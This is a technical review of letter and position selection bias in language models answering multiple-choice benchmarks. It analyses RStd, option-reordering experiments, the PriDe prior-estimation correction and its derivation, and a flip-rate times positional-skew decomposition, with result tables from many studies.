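A model that answers every question correctly has a recall of 100% for every letter and so an RStd of zero, even if the correct answers are spread unevenly across the letters. Llama 30B had an RStd of 8.5 points on MMLU. The answer-moving test also gives four recalls, one in each column, and their standard deviation for this model is 9.7 points.

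The two figures differ because an ordinary test measures each letter's recall on a different set of questions. If the questions with the answer C happen to be harder, C has a lower recall even in an unbiased model. Using RStd to measure bias therefore assumes that the correct answers are placed at random. Zheng and colleagues tested this by shuffling the options, which did not change RStd much. Ok and colleagues avoid the assumption by testing each question with every rotation of its options, so that every question contributes to the recall of every letter.

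Small benchmarks also add noise. ARC-Challenge has about 290 questions for each correct letter. For a model with 84% accuracy, the standard error of the recall for each letter is about 2 points, so an RStd of nearly 2 would arise by chance.

### Shuffling and removing the letters

To find the cause of the bias, Zheng and colleagues changed the labels in front of the options. The results for GPT-3.5-turbo were:

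| Labels | RStd, MMLU | RStd, ARC | Accuracy, MMLU | Accuracy, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letters in order | 5.5 | 3.3 | 67.2% | 84.3% |
| Capital letters, shuffled | 5.1 | 3.7 | 63.9% | 80.3% |
| No labels | 1.0 | 0.6 | 66.7% | 84.9% |
| Digits | 3.8 | 2.1 | 65.8% | 82.3% |
| Lower-case letters | 6.8 | 2.1 | 67.0% | 83.1% |
| Capital letters in brackets | 8.1 | 4.0 | 66.5% | 82.4% |

The uneven recalls could come from letter bias or position bias. After shuffling, the labels might run B, D, A, C down the page, and over many questions each letter appears on every line. A preference for a line then helps all the letters equally and doesn't make their recalls uneven. If position bias had caused the unevenness, shuffling would have moved RStd towards zero. On MMLU, RStd fell only from 5.5 to 5.1, so letter bias must account for most of the unevenness.

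The second step removes the letter labels, so any remaining bias must come from position. RStd fell to 1.0, which means position accounts for little of the bias. Across all 20 models, removing the letters lowered RStd on MMLU by an average of 6.4 points. They concluded that letter bias is the main cause of selection bias, and that position bias exists but varies irregularly between models and tasks.

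The shuffling step is the stronger of the two, although it puts the letters in an unusual order, such as B, D, A, C. Shuffling lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy by 3 to 4 points, which suggests that the model was less certain. A given preference changes more answers when the model is less certain, so the RStd of 5.1 may overstate the letter bias in a normal list.

Removing the letters has a more serious problem, because it also changes how the software reads the answer. GPT-3.5-turbo had to write out the whole option, and the open models were scored with the cloze method, adjusted for length. A preference for the first option listed might affect which symbol a model chooses but not which text it copies, so removing the letters could hide position bias along with letter bias. The accuracies show that the task changed a good deal for some models. Llama 13B's accuracy on ARC fell from 51.3% to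 27.8%, close to guessing.

Removing the letters did not always reduce the bias. In Llama 2 13B, RStd rose from 7.5 to 9.6 on MMLU and from 6.0 to 11.5 on ARC. Llama 2 70B had smaller increases on both, and in Falcon 40B RStd on MMLU fell only slightly, from 6.7 to 6.1. Zheng and colleagues suggest that letter bias and position bias had partly cancelled each other in the Llama 2 models, so removing the letters exposed the position bias. This is plausible, but if the two biases can cancel, the drop in RStd after removing the letters doesn't measure how much the letters contributed.

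The results with other label sets do not distinguish letter bias from position bias. Lower-case letters, digits and brackets left a bias of 3.8 to 8.1 points on MMLU, which Zheng and colleagues count as evidence for letter bias. Position bias would produce the same result, because changing the labels leaves the options in the same positions. Separating the two explanations requires knowing whether the model still favours the same line under the new labels, and RStd is a single number that does not show which line is favoured.

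In *SCOPE*, Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025) tested Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, with the option letters removed, the option order randomised, or both. Either change alone made the model's choices more even and left MMLU accuracy between 64% and 68%. Both changes together made the choices most even, but accuracy was 23.8%, slightly below chance. A model that scores well with either change alone should not drop to chance with both, so a scoring fault seems more likely than a real effect, and that condition can't support a conclusion about bias. A simpler and more useful test in the same paper moved the correct answers to the positions the model seldom chose, which lowered its accuracy from 67.0% to 53.3%.

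### Changing the letters and the lines separately

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, kept the letters in every condition and reversed one thing at a time. With the radiator question as an example, their four layouts would be:

| Layout | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 | Line 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A. heat | B. light | C. solar | D. electrical |
| Letters reversed | D. heat | C. light | B. solar | A. electrical |
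| Lines reversed | D. electrical | C. solar | B. light | A. heat |
| Contents reversed | A. electrical | B. solar | C. light | D. heat |

Reversing the letters gives each option a new letter on the same line, while reversing the lines moves each option together with its letter. A model with only a letter preference will change some answers in the first case and none in the second, and a model with only a position preference will do the opposite. Both layouts have D, C, B, A down the side, so this unusual order affects them about equally.

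For the three stronger models (PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5), reversing the lines changed more answers than reversing the letters in 17 of 18 combinations of model and dataset. On MMLU, Gemini Pro changed 32.1% of its answers when the lines were reversed and 19.0% when the letters were. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 31.0% and 24.2%. This appears to contradict the earlier result, which came from a version of GPT-3.5 only five months older.

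Part of the conflict may come from the reversal design. Reversal exchanges A with D and B with C, so it cannot detect a preference for B and C over A and D. GPT-3.5 seems to have had this preference. On ARC it answered B or C 59.7% of the time, although these were correct for 53.0% of the questions. The two studies also used different measures. One counts changed answers even if the changes favour no particular letter, while the other, RStd, measures only a consistent preference.

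Two-option questions do not have this blind spot, and on them the Llama 2 models gave remarkably clear results. In Winogrande, a test in which the model decides which of two words fits a gap, the shares of changed answers were:

| Model | Letters reversed | Lines reversed | Contents reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 97% | 100% |
| Llama 2 13B | 89% | 4% | 100% |
| Llama 2 70B | 96% | 20% | 100% |

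The 7B model almost always chose the same line, regardless of its letter, while the two larger models mostly chose the same letter, regardless of its line. All three scored close to chance on this test, so knowledge had little influence on their choices. The usual check for bias, which reverses the order of the answers but keeps the letters in place, makes the three models look identical.

*Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) found the same kind of letter preference in Llama 2 by accident. When judging whether a text was positive or negative, the model preferred the answer labeled B. At first it seemed to prefer whichever answer came last, but when the labels were swapped, it preferred the first. The preference disappeared with the labels P and N, but these are also the initials of the two answers, which may have made the task easier.

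### Position bias and uncertainty

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) proposed a different explanation at about the same time as Zheng and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*. They calculated how accurate GPT-4 and InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, would be if someone who knew the answers picked the worst or the best order of options for each question. On logic puzzles with three options, GPT-4 scored 92.3% in the original order, 84.2% in the worst and 97.3% in the best. InstructGPT scored 64.0%, 24.6% and 98.7%. These ranges are wider than those of the answer-moving test because the order can differ from question to question.

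They conjectured that an answer changes when the model is uncertain between its top two or three options and their positions in the list favour one of them, in a way that depends on the question. In support of the role of uncertainty, they found that the ranges were wider on tasks where the models made more errors. Deleting all but the two leading options hardly improved accuracy, so the less likely options had not been causing the problem.

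The placement of the two leading options made a large difference. The effect of order was usually greatest when one was first on the list and the other last, and smallest when they were next to each other. On CommonsenseQA, keeping GPT-4's two leading options in the first two places and reordering only the rest left 22.7% of the original range in accuracy.

The evidence that uncertainty plays a role is convincing, but it does not show that models prefer positions rather than letters, because a slight letter bias would also change the answer only when options are nearly tied. The letters stayed in their usual order, so the first and last of the five positions were always labelled A and E. The results therefore fit a preference for certain letters and a preference for certain positions equally well, an objection that Zheng and colleagues raised themselves.

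The distinction can be ignored for some purposes. For example, Zheng and colleagues' own correction, PriDe, removes both preferences as one prior. But it matters when an evaluator changes the labels. If the options are numbered 1 to 4, a correction for a preference for B is useless, while a correction for a preference for the second position may still work.

### Where the preferences come from

The obvious suspect is the training data. If C is the most common correct answer in the examinations a model has read, the model might learn to answer C when in doubt. Zheng and colleagues looked for this by comparing models of different sizes within a family, which learn from the same data, and found no shared pattern. The Llama 2 results on ARC from Wei and colleagues show how large the differences can be:

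| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 22.6% | 26.5% | 26.5% | 24.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 57.4% | 20.0% | 22.6% | 0.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.4% | 42.0% | 43.4% | 13.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.2% | 31.8% | 41.7% | 19.3% |

This rules out the idea that models simply copy the letter frequencies of their training data, but the data could still be an influence, because a small model and a large one can learn different preferences from the same text. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the data, training order, model size and training settings interact, but they did not test this.

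Many small models answer A almost regardless of the question, which may be because "A" is also an English word that often starts sentences. *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2024) suggests this explanation after finding that 11 of 13 models kept answering A when the options were reordered. This result shows that the models were not following the content, but it does not rule out a preference for the first position, because A still labels the first option after reordering.

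*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) tested the explanation directly by giving small models both "A" and "I" as labels. "I" is also a common way to begin a sentence, and the models' preference shifted to it, which a preference for first place can't explain. With labels that have similar frequencies in English, such as R, S, N and L, letter bias became somewhat less common and position bias grew in models of all sizes. The two preferences apparently compete, and position has more influence when no label stands out. This would also explain why bias increased in some Llama 2 models after the letters were removed.

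Post-training also changes the preferences. In Zheng and colleagues' results on MMLU, the chat version of Llama 2 7B had a lower RStd than the base model (13.5 against 23.0), but the chat version of the 70B model had a much higher one (12.8 against 4.1). Solved examples in the prompt can change the preferences too. Llama 30B chose C too rarely without examples and too often with five. Within one model and one prompt format, the preferences were more stable, and Llama 30B favoured A and B across all the benchmarks. Telling GPT-3.5-turbo that the options were in random order and that it should consider them without bias did not lower its RStd on MMLU, which was 6.1 with the instruction and 5.5 without it.

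### Models from 2025 and 2026

Selection bias is still common in open models. Ok and colleagues repeated the answer-moving test with 41 of them, mostly released in 2024 and 2025. On benchmarks with at least three options, accuracy was on average 16.7 points higher when the correct answers were at the best letter than when they were at the worst. The letters stayed in order while the answers rotated, so the figure combines letter and position bias.

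In *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025) tested models on 899 questions from Chilean teacher examinations, swapping the correct answer with the option at each letter in turn. Some models did worse when the correct answer was at D, but the researchers note that they can't tell whether the models were avoiding the letter or the fourth position. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that when writing questions, nearly all the models it tested also seldom put the correct answer at D. Without letters, the models put it first more often, so the labels seem to have reduced a position bias in this case.

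The strongest models show little or no preference on ordinary questions. Ok and colleagues tested three closed models (gpt-6.1-sol, gpt-6-luna and gpt-5.6-terra) on 535 MMLU questions in four rotations. The standard deviation of the letter shares was below 0.4 percentage points for each model, and a conservative statistical test detected no preference.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found a similar result for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and others on questions from the US law school admission test. Shuffling the options changed the results of the leading models on 0.5% to 6.2% of the questions and those of small models on 25% to 30%. In the small models, gains and losses were about equal, which the paper takes as a sign of randomness rather than position bias. This inference is weak because, if the correct answers are evenly spread before and after the shuffle, even a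 strong preference for one letter will help about as often as it hurts. The share of answers given to each letter is better evidence, and it did not differ significantly from an even split.

A model that knows nearly all the answers has few occasions to show a preference. Ovcharov created such occasions by hiding the question and showing only the four options. The table gives the choices of six models on 8,128 of the Ukrainian items, from which he had removed those that Claude Haiku 4.5 could often answer without the question:

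| Model | A | B | C | D | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 0% | 7% | 1% | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2% | 59% | 29% | 10% | 27.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5% | 21% | 31% | 43% | 25.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8% | 20% | 30% | 42% | 32.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 24% | 26% | 24% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.6 | 24% | 27% | 27% | 22% | 51.5% |

Llama 3.1 8B beat chance only because it favoured A, which was correct for 29% of these items. Three newer and larger models almost never chose A. GPT-5.6 could often recognise the right answer from the options alone, so its even split of answers is not evidence that it lacks a preference. The model gpt-oss-120b also split its answers evenly, and this is better evidence of no preference because it was close to guessing.

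Ovcharov then ran the answer-moving test on 400 of the items, again without the question. If a model ignores the content, its accuracy when the correct answer is in a given place equals the rate at which it chooses that place, so the four accuracies add up to 100%. For Sonnet 4.6, they ranged from 12.2% at A to 65.0% at D and added up to 143%. The model therefore had a very strong preference for D but also showed some recognition of the content.

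Finally, Ovcharov replaced the Latin letters with Cyrillic letters or digits. If the preference were for particular tokens, it should have changed. Sonnet 4.6 chose the first option 9.2% of the time with Latin letters, 9.8% with Cyrillic letters and 9.0% with digits. The rate for the last option varied more, at 41.5%, 47.7% and 31.0%. He concludes that the bias comes mainly from position and secondarily from the tokens, the opposite of what Zheng and colleagues found for older models.

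His test does not rule out that a model could avoid the first symbol of any familiar series, wherever that symbol appears. The Latin A, the Cyrillic А and the digit 1 are different tokens, but each comes first in its series. Ruling this out would require labels that are out of order, as in the shuffled lists that GPT-3.5-turbo received in 2023.

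## Estimating the prior by reordering the options

PriDe ("debiasing with prior estimation"), the correction by Zheng and colleagues, treats letter bias and position bias as a single prior for each letter. Rotating the contents of the options while the letters stay in place separates this prior from the effect of the content. The method needs no empty input or answer key.

### Deriving the prior

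PriDe rests on an assumption about how the prior and the content combine. Take a question with $n$ options. Let $w_\ell$ be the prior for letter $\ell$ and $b_j$ the model's belief in option $j$, with each set of numbers summing to one. In rotation $r$, the option at letter $\ell$ is $c_r(\ell)$. The assumption is that the letter probability is proportional to the product of the two:

$$q_r(\ell) = \frac{w_\ell \, b_{c_r(\ell)}}{Z_r},$$

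where $Z_r$ is the sum of these products over all the letters. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which one can then average over the $n$ rotations. Each option stands at letter $\ell$ exactly once, so the belief term becomes the average over all the options:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{r} \log q_r(\ell) = \log w_\ell + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} \log b_j - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r} \log Z_r.$$

The last two terms are the same for every letter, so they cancel in a softmax. A softmax of the averages on the left therefore gives the prior $w$ exactly.

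Doing this for every question would take $n$ passes through the network each time. PriDe does it for a random sample, typically 5% of the questions, and averages the resulting priors into one shared prior $\bar{w}$. Every other question needs only one pass, in its original order, followed by a division:

$$\hat{b}_{c(\ell)} \propto \frac{q(\ell)}{\bar{w}_\ell}.$$

The sampled questions already have a full set of runs, so PriDe answers them by averaging each option's probability over the rotations.

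### An example with three options

Suppose the prior for A, B and C is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the model's belief in three options X, Y and Z is 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20. In the original order the products are 0.175, 0.135 and 0.040. Dividing them by their sum, 0.35, gives letter probabilities of 0.50, 0.39 and 0.11, so the model answers A, which is X, although it favours Y. The three rotations look like this:

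| Option at A, B, C | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 0.500 | 0.386 | 0.114 | X |
| Z, X, Y | 0.339 | 0.356 | 0.305 | X |
| Y, Z, X | 0.634 | 0.169 | 0.197 | Y |

Averaging logarithms and exponentiating the result gives a geometric mean. The geometric means of the three columns are 0.475, 0.285 and 0.190, and rescaling them to sum to one recovers the prior of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Dividing the first row by this prior gives 1.00, 1.29 and 0.57. Rescaling these values gives 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20, the belief that the example started from.

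A majority vote over the three orders would wrongly pick X, which ranks first in two of them. Averaging each option's probabilities across the orders does better. X has probabilities of 0.500, 0.356 and 0.197, which average 0.351, while Y averages 0.442 and Z averages 0.207. These averages put Y first and are close to the true belief, but they don't match it exactly.

### Averaging by option

Plain averaging of this kind is older than PriDe, and Zheng and colleagues use it as their baseline. Averaging the log probabilities for each option removes the prior exactly. In the example, the geometric means for X, Y and Z are 0.327, 0.421 and 0.187, which rescale to 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20. *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) gives the general proof, which is the derivation above with the roles of letters and options exchanged. Each option appears once under every letter, so the prior adds the same constant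 to every option's average, and rescaling removes it.

The choice between probabilities and logarithms matters most when the prior is very strong. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 3 billion parameters to follow a written set of values, then tested them on 678 questions with four possible courses of action. Their small post-trained models chose the first letter about 95% of the time regardless of the content, even when given solved examples or asked to reason step by step. A model like that can't score much above 30% with the options in a single order, because A is correct for only about a quarter of the questions.

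They therefore ran each question in all four rotations and added up the log-probabilities of each option:

$$s(j) = \sum_{r} \log q_r(\ell_r(j)),$$

where $\ell_r(j)$ is the letter in front of option $j$ in rotation $r$. The option with the highest sum was the answer. Scored this way, the 3-billion-parameter models reached about 67%. Their letter probabilities evidently depended a good deal on the content even though their answers hardly did.

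A plain average of the probabilities could lose most of the difference between the model's beliefs about the options. Suppose the prior is 0.97 for A and 0.01 for each other letter, and the belief is 0.40 for one option and 0.20 for each of the other three. Averaging the logarithms recovers 0.40 and 0.20. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.26 and 0.25, which are so close that a slight disturbance could change the answer.

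Minder and colleagues state that the sum cancels the position prior exactly. This is true if the prior is the same in all four rotations, which they did not test. They compared the method with written answers on 240 of the questions, and the scores were 92.5% and 90.8%. But they used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a much larger model, for that comparison, so the agreement is little evidence about models that nearly always answer A.

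The sum can be used to choose an answer but not to state a confidence. Adding three log-probabilities instead of averaging them raises each belief to the third power. In the three-option example, this would turn Y's 45% into 64%, and more rotations would exaggerate it further.

Averaging logarithms also gives great weight to very small probabilities. If an option has probability 0.9 in three orders and 0.0001 in the fourth, its geometric mean is 0.09. Another option with 0.1 in the first three orders and nearly 1 in the fourth has a geometric mean of 0.18, so it is chosen even though the plain averages are 0.675 for the first option and 0.325 for the second. The problem is worse when an interface doesn't return probabilities. For GPT-3.5-turbo, Zheng and colleagues drew 100 answers per prompt and used the frequency of each letter as its probability. A letter that never appears among the 100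 has an estimated probability of zero, which has no logarithm, so the calculation needs a minimum probability above zero.

How the orders are combined has made little difference to accuracy on ordinary benchmarks. *Bits or permutations?* (Khan, L and Misri, 2026) compared mean probabilities, mean log-probabilities and majority votes over four rotations in two small Qwen3 models, using 1,200 questions. With the weights rounded to four bits, the three methods were within about half a percentage point of each other, less than the sampling error, and all were better than a single order. Without rounding, the mean probability raised accuracy from 49.4% to 54.8% in the 0.6-billion-parameter model and from 67.4% to 71.2% in the 1.7-billion-parameter one. More than half of each gain came from adding the second order, even though two rotations can't place every option at every letter.

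### Cost and effect on the answers

Running every possible order of $n$ options takes $n!$ passes per question, which is 24 for four options and over 3.6 million for ten. Rotation takes $n$ passes. PriDe with a 5% sample averages 1.15 passes per four-option question, because 5% of the questions need four passes and the rest need one. This table gives the average changes, in percentage points, for the 20 models that Zheng and colleagues tested on ARC-Challenge. RStd is their measure of how much accuracy varies across the option letters.

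| Method | Passes per question | Change in RStd | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging over rotations | 4 | −8.6 | +5.7 |
| PriDe, 5% sample | 1.15 | −5.6 | +1.3 |
| PriDe, 40% sample | 2.2 | −7.3 | +2.9 |
| PriDe, 80% sample | 3.4 | −8.5 | +4.9 |

PriDe gets about two-thirds of the reduction in RStd for a small fraction of the extra computation, but less than a quarter of the gain in accuracy. Larger samples narrow the gap mostly because PriDe answers the sampled questions by averaging. If 80% of the questions gain 5.7 points and the rest gain about 1.3, the average gain is 4.8 points, almost exactly the result in the last row. The shared prior hardly changed between samples of 2% and 20%, so there is little reason to use a large sample just to estimate it.

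If the assumptions behind PriDe held exactly, dividing and averaging would usually choose the same options, and their accuracies would be about equal. The gap suggests that averaging also removes other errors, such as those that occur only when certain options appear in a certain order. The increase in accuracy after averaging is therefore not a measure of how much the letter prior had lowered the model's accuracy.

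PriDe changes fewer answers than averaging, and mostly uncertain ones. On MMLU it changed 4.0% of GPT-3.5-turbo's answers, while averaging changed 15.1%. The model's average probability for its chosen letter was 0.86 over all questions but 0.46 where PriDe changed the answer. The new answer had nearly always been the model's second choice. As with RBCorr, correcting such near-ties brought only a limited benefit. Of the changed answers, 41% went from wrong to right, 35% from right to wrong, and the rest from one wrong option to another.

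The correction can also make the bias worse. Llama 2 70B had a fairly low RStd of 4.1 on MMLU, and PriDe raised it to 5.7. A shared prior can easily increase the bias when the model has little overall preference and its preferences vary from question to question.

Averaging also flattens the probabilities, because the model's probabilities differ between orders. Zheng and colleagues report that GPT-3.5-turbo's average top probability fell from 0.86 to 0.41 after averaging and stayed at 0.86 after PriDe. They compare averaging to combining several experts, whose joint judgement is more moderate. Some drop is expected, but this one looks too large. In their answer-moving test, the model was right 67% of the time on average across the four letters. If it is about equally confident in every order, at most 0.33 of the 0.86 can belong to wrong answers, so the right option should keep at least 0.53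 after averaging, which is more than the reported 0.41.

An extra softmax applied to the averaged probabilities would explain the figure, because its output for four options cannot exceed 0.475, and all 20 models in the comparison have averages below that. Khan and colleagues found a much smaller drop, from 0.91 to 0.80 in the larger Qwen3 model and from 0.68 to 0.58 in the smaller one.

### Using the prior on other subjects

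Zheng and colleagues tested whether a prior estimated on one subject works on others. They used the four subject areas of MMLU and ARC-Challenge as five domains, estimated the prior on 5% of one domain, and applied it to the rest. This still reduced selection bias, but accuracy fell slightly when the domains were very different, for example when a prior from the humanities or STEM part of MMLU was applied to ARC. They recommend estimating the prior again whenever the subject matter changes, which takes little compute. Transfer was slightly worse with five solved examples in the prompt, as expected if the examples also change which options the model prefers.

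Dividing by the wrong prior lowers accuracy because it introduces a letter preference that the model didn't have. Suppose a model has no letter preference on a new subject and gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. Dividing by the earlier prior of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives 0.90, 1.17 and 1.00, which changes the answer from A to B and moves A to last place.

Ok and colleagues measured this effect with a control on their 41 open models. They divided each model's answer probabilities by its estimated prior, and then by the same prior with its values assigned to the wrong letters. Dividing by the estimated prior raised accuracy by 0.5 percentage points on average, while dividing by the misassigned one lowered it by 0.6. The estimate therefore contains information about which letters a model prefers, although using it improves accuracy only slightly.

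The prior also depends on the number of options, since a prior over the letters A to D doesn't include a probability for E. *SATA-BENCH* (2025) had to adapt the method for questions with several correct answers. Newer approaches also use PriDe as a baseline. For example, *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) rewards the model during training for giving the same answer when the options are reordered.

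### Do the assumptions hold?

The derivation allows each question to have its own prior, as long as that prior stays the same in all the rotations. Only the shortcut of dividing by a shared average requires the prior to be the same for all questions. Zheng and colleagues support the shortcut by noting that the average is stable across sample sizes, but an average can be stable even if the individual priors vary widely. For example, a model might favor A on history questions and D on arithmetic, and every large mixed sample would still give the same, nearly even prior.

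If the answer probabilities for each question were a prior times a belief, removing that question's own prior would give the same answer in every order, except for ties. Ok and colleagues found that many answers still changed with the order after PriDe's correction, which shares one prior across questions. They do not separate the possible causes, which include errors in the estimated prior, priors that differ between questions, and answer probabilities that are not a prior times a belief.

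They also added an artificial letter preference to the logits of real models on MMLU, and PriDe largely removed this preference, whichever letters it favoured. This confirms that PriDe works on a preference that multiplies the probabilities, but not that the models' own preferences take that form.

The second assumption is that the belief does not depend on the order of the options. Some options violate this assumption by definition. "Both A and B" means something different after a rotation, and "none of the above" makes sense only at the end of the list. The failure is harder to see with other options, because a rotation keeps most neighbouring options together. In the four rotations of the radiator question, "light" directly follows "heat" three times. If reading one option changes how the model judges the next, the average over rotations will include that effect.

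Reversing the list changes what precedes each option, which tests whether the averaged answer depends on that order. *AnyJev Technical Report* averaged log-probabilities over all rotations, then repeated this with the reversed list. The answer changed on 13.8% of the items in the banking20 dataset and 18.3% in newsgroups. Khan and colleagues made the same comparison with averaged probabilities, and the answers differed on 15% of the questions for the larger Qwen3 model and 19% for the smaller one. To make the answer reproducible, *AnyJev Technical Report* sorts the options alphabetically before rotating them, so that the same set of options always produces the same prompts. The answer still depends on which options happen to be next to each other alphabetically.

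The third assumption is that prior and belief multiply. *BayesBench* (2026), a test of how models revise their beliefs as evidence arrives, assumes instead that each position raises or lowers the probability of the option placed there by a fixed amount. These changes sum to zero across the positions, so averaging the probabilities over the rotations removes them exactly, while averaging the logarithms removes them only approximately.

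An additive prior can't always work, because a probability can't fall below zero. In Phi-3-mini's answers to the radiator question, "heat" had a probability of 0.44 at B and 0.32 at D, so an additive prior would lower every option's probability by 0.12 when it moved from B to D. But "solar" had a probability of about zero in both positions. Multiplying the prior by the belief fits better. With a prior 200 times as large for A as for each other letter, and a belief of 98% in "heat", the products match the published probabilities to two decimals in all three orders.

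The two assumptions lead to very different confidence in the answer. On those same values, "heat" would get almost all the probability in the original order, where it is option A. Both methods choose "heat", but one puts the model's belief in it at 98%, and the other, a plain average over the four orders, puts it at 55%. A single question can't show which method is more accurate for models in general.

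### Is the quotient a "true belief"?

Zheng and colleagues write that the quotient reflects the model's "true belief about the option content". If the assumptions hold, the quotient follows an option when it moves to another letter, as such a belief should. But a preference unrelated to the question, such as one for a common wording or a convenient length, would also follow the option. So would whatever allowed GPT-5.6 to pick the right answer to half of the Ukrainian examination items with the question hidden.

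*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) studies one such preference. It proposes a correction that treats an option's popularity as a prior and reweights the probabilities to offset it. On questions designed as popularity traps, accuracy rose by 16 to 50 percentage points in the eight models shown. Trap questions are the most favourable test for such a correction, so the gains would be smaller on an ordinary benchmark. The results still show that a large bias can remain in what would be classed as belief under PriDe. Rotating the options cannot reveal this bias, because a popular option is equally popular whichever letter it is given.

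The derivation does not use the correct answers, so calling the number "true" does not mean it is a reliable confidence. The size of the estimated prior is also an uncertain guide to behaviour. Zheng and colleagues found that the prior usually identified the letters a model favoured, but in Llama 7B and 13B its size did not match how strongly accuracy varied between letters. They suspect poor calibration is the reason.

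"Content preference" would be a more accurate name, because it means only that the preference follows the text of the options. Even that is only partly true where reversing the list changes the averaged answer. On those questions, the model has no single preference among the contents that a correction could recover.

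## How often answers change with the order, and where they land

Bias scores such as RStd measure how unevenly a model treats the option letters, but not how many of its answers depend on the order of the options. A model that occasionally defaults to A can get the same score as one that changes most of its answers after every reordering. Ok and colleagues therefore separately measure how often the answer changes with the order and which letters the changing answers fall on. They proved that a common measure of selection bias equals the product of the two.

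### Flip rate times positional skew

They ask each question once per rotation, so a four-option question gets four answers. A question *flips* if the model does not choose the same option content every time, and the *flip rate* is the share of questions that flip. Phi-3-mini answered A in all four rotations of the radiator question, but the question flipped because A held a different option each time. A question that doesn't flip is *stable*, whether the chosen option is right or wrong.

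Only the flipping questions can make the letter counts uneven over the whole benchmark. If a model always chooses "heat" on a stable question, and the rotations put "heat" once at each letter, its four answers are one A, one B, one C and one D. The *positional skew* is the standard deviation of the letters' shares among the answers to the flipping questions. With four options, it is zero when each letter gets a quarter of these answers and 0.433 when one letter gets them all.

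For the proof, let $K$ be the number of options, $F$ the flip rate, $g_\ell$ the share of the flipping questions' answers that fall on letter $\ell$, and $f_\ell$ the share of all answers that do. A stable question gives every letter a share of $1/K$, so

$$f_\ell = (1-F)\,\frac{1}{K} + F g_\ell, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad f_\ell - \frac{1}{K} = F\left(g_\ell - \frac{1}{K}\right).$$

Each letter's deviation from an even share is $F$ times its deviation among the flipping questions. A standard deviation scales by the same factor as the deviations it summarises, which gives

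$$\mathrm{SD}(f) = F \times \mathrm{SD}(g).$$

The left side is the *pooled spread*, the standard deviation of the letters' shares of all answers. The right side is the flip rate times the positional skew. None of these quantities requires an answer key.

Suppose a model answers ten four-option questions in all four rotations. On eight of them it chooses the same content every time, and on the other two it always answers A. The flip rate is 0.2, and the skew among the flipping questions is $\sqrt{(0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2)/4} = 0.433$, so the product of the two is 0.087. Counting the letters directly gives the same result. The stable questions contribute eight of each letter and the flipping ones add eight As, which makes 16 As and eight each of B, C and D. The shares are therefore 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.087.

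Another model could have the same letter counts across its 40 answers while flipping on eight of the ten questions. If the 32 answers to those eight are 14 As and six each of B, C and D, the skew is only 0.108, but the product is again 0.087. The letter counts alone can't distinguish the two models, although the order affects four times as many questions in the second.

The identity is exact for any set of orders that shows each option equally often at each position. With four random orders, its two sides typically differed by about a sixth, because stable questions then also add some unevenness. Like the answer-moving test, the positional skew combines letter bias and position bias.

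Khan and colleagues later reported a "slot skew" as the second factor, where the changing answers land, but they computed it over all answers, so it corresponds to the product of the two factors. In the smaller of their two Qwen3 models, the slot skew rose from 0.146 to 0.526 when they rounded the weights to four bits. The share of questions whose answer changed in at least one of eight orders rose from 77% to 93%. Dividing the slot skew by this share gives about 0.19 before rounding and 0.57 after, out of a maximum of 0.75. Rounding therefore mainly affected where the changing answers landed, since the answers to most questions already changed with the order.

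A single model's lean toward one position can also differ between tasks, even when its flip rate barely changes. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a supplied list of options, on pairs of items in both orders. In one study, the flip rate was 8.8% and the model leaned toward whichever item came second. In another, the flip rate was 8.5% and the model showed almost no lean.

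### What the two factors track

Ok and colleagues measured both factors in their 41 open models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using 12 benchmarks with two, four or ten options per question. They did not test every model on every benchmark, which left 446 model-benchmark pairs. They used the first-token readout, which involves no random sampling, so they could attribute a changed answer to the order.

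More accurate combinations tend to have lower flip rates. Spearman's rank correlation between accuracy and flip rate is −0.95, where −1 would mean that the two rankings are exact opposites. The correlation between accuracy and skew is only −0.33.

Part of the strong correlation follows from arithmetic. Every flipping question has at least one wrong answer among its $K$ answers, so the flip rate can't exceed $K$ times the error rate. For example, a model with 95% accuracy on four-option questions can flip on at most 20% of them. Where this limit applies, the correlation was no stronger than the limit alone would produce. But on four-option benchmarks where accuracy was 75% or lower, the limit doesn't restrict the flip rate, and the correlation was still −0.88.

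Within a model, the flips occur mostly on questions where two options are nearly tied. Ok and colleagues tested how well the gap between the two highest letter probabilities in the original order separates flipping questions from stable ones. The median AUC was 0.85. This is the chance that a randomly chosen flipping question has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen stable one, and an uninformative gap would give 0.5. Among questions that a model got wrong in every rotation, the AUC was still 0.76, so the gap does more than separate right answers from wrong ones. This supports the conjecture by Pezeshkpour and Hruschka that order matters most when a model is uncertain, although neither study varied the uncertainty to test whether it causes the flips.

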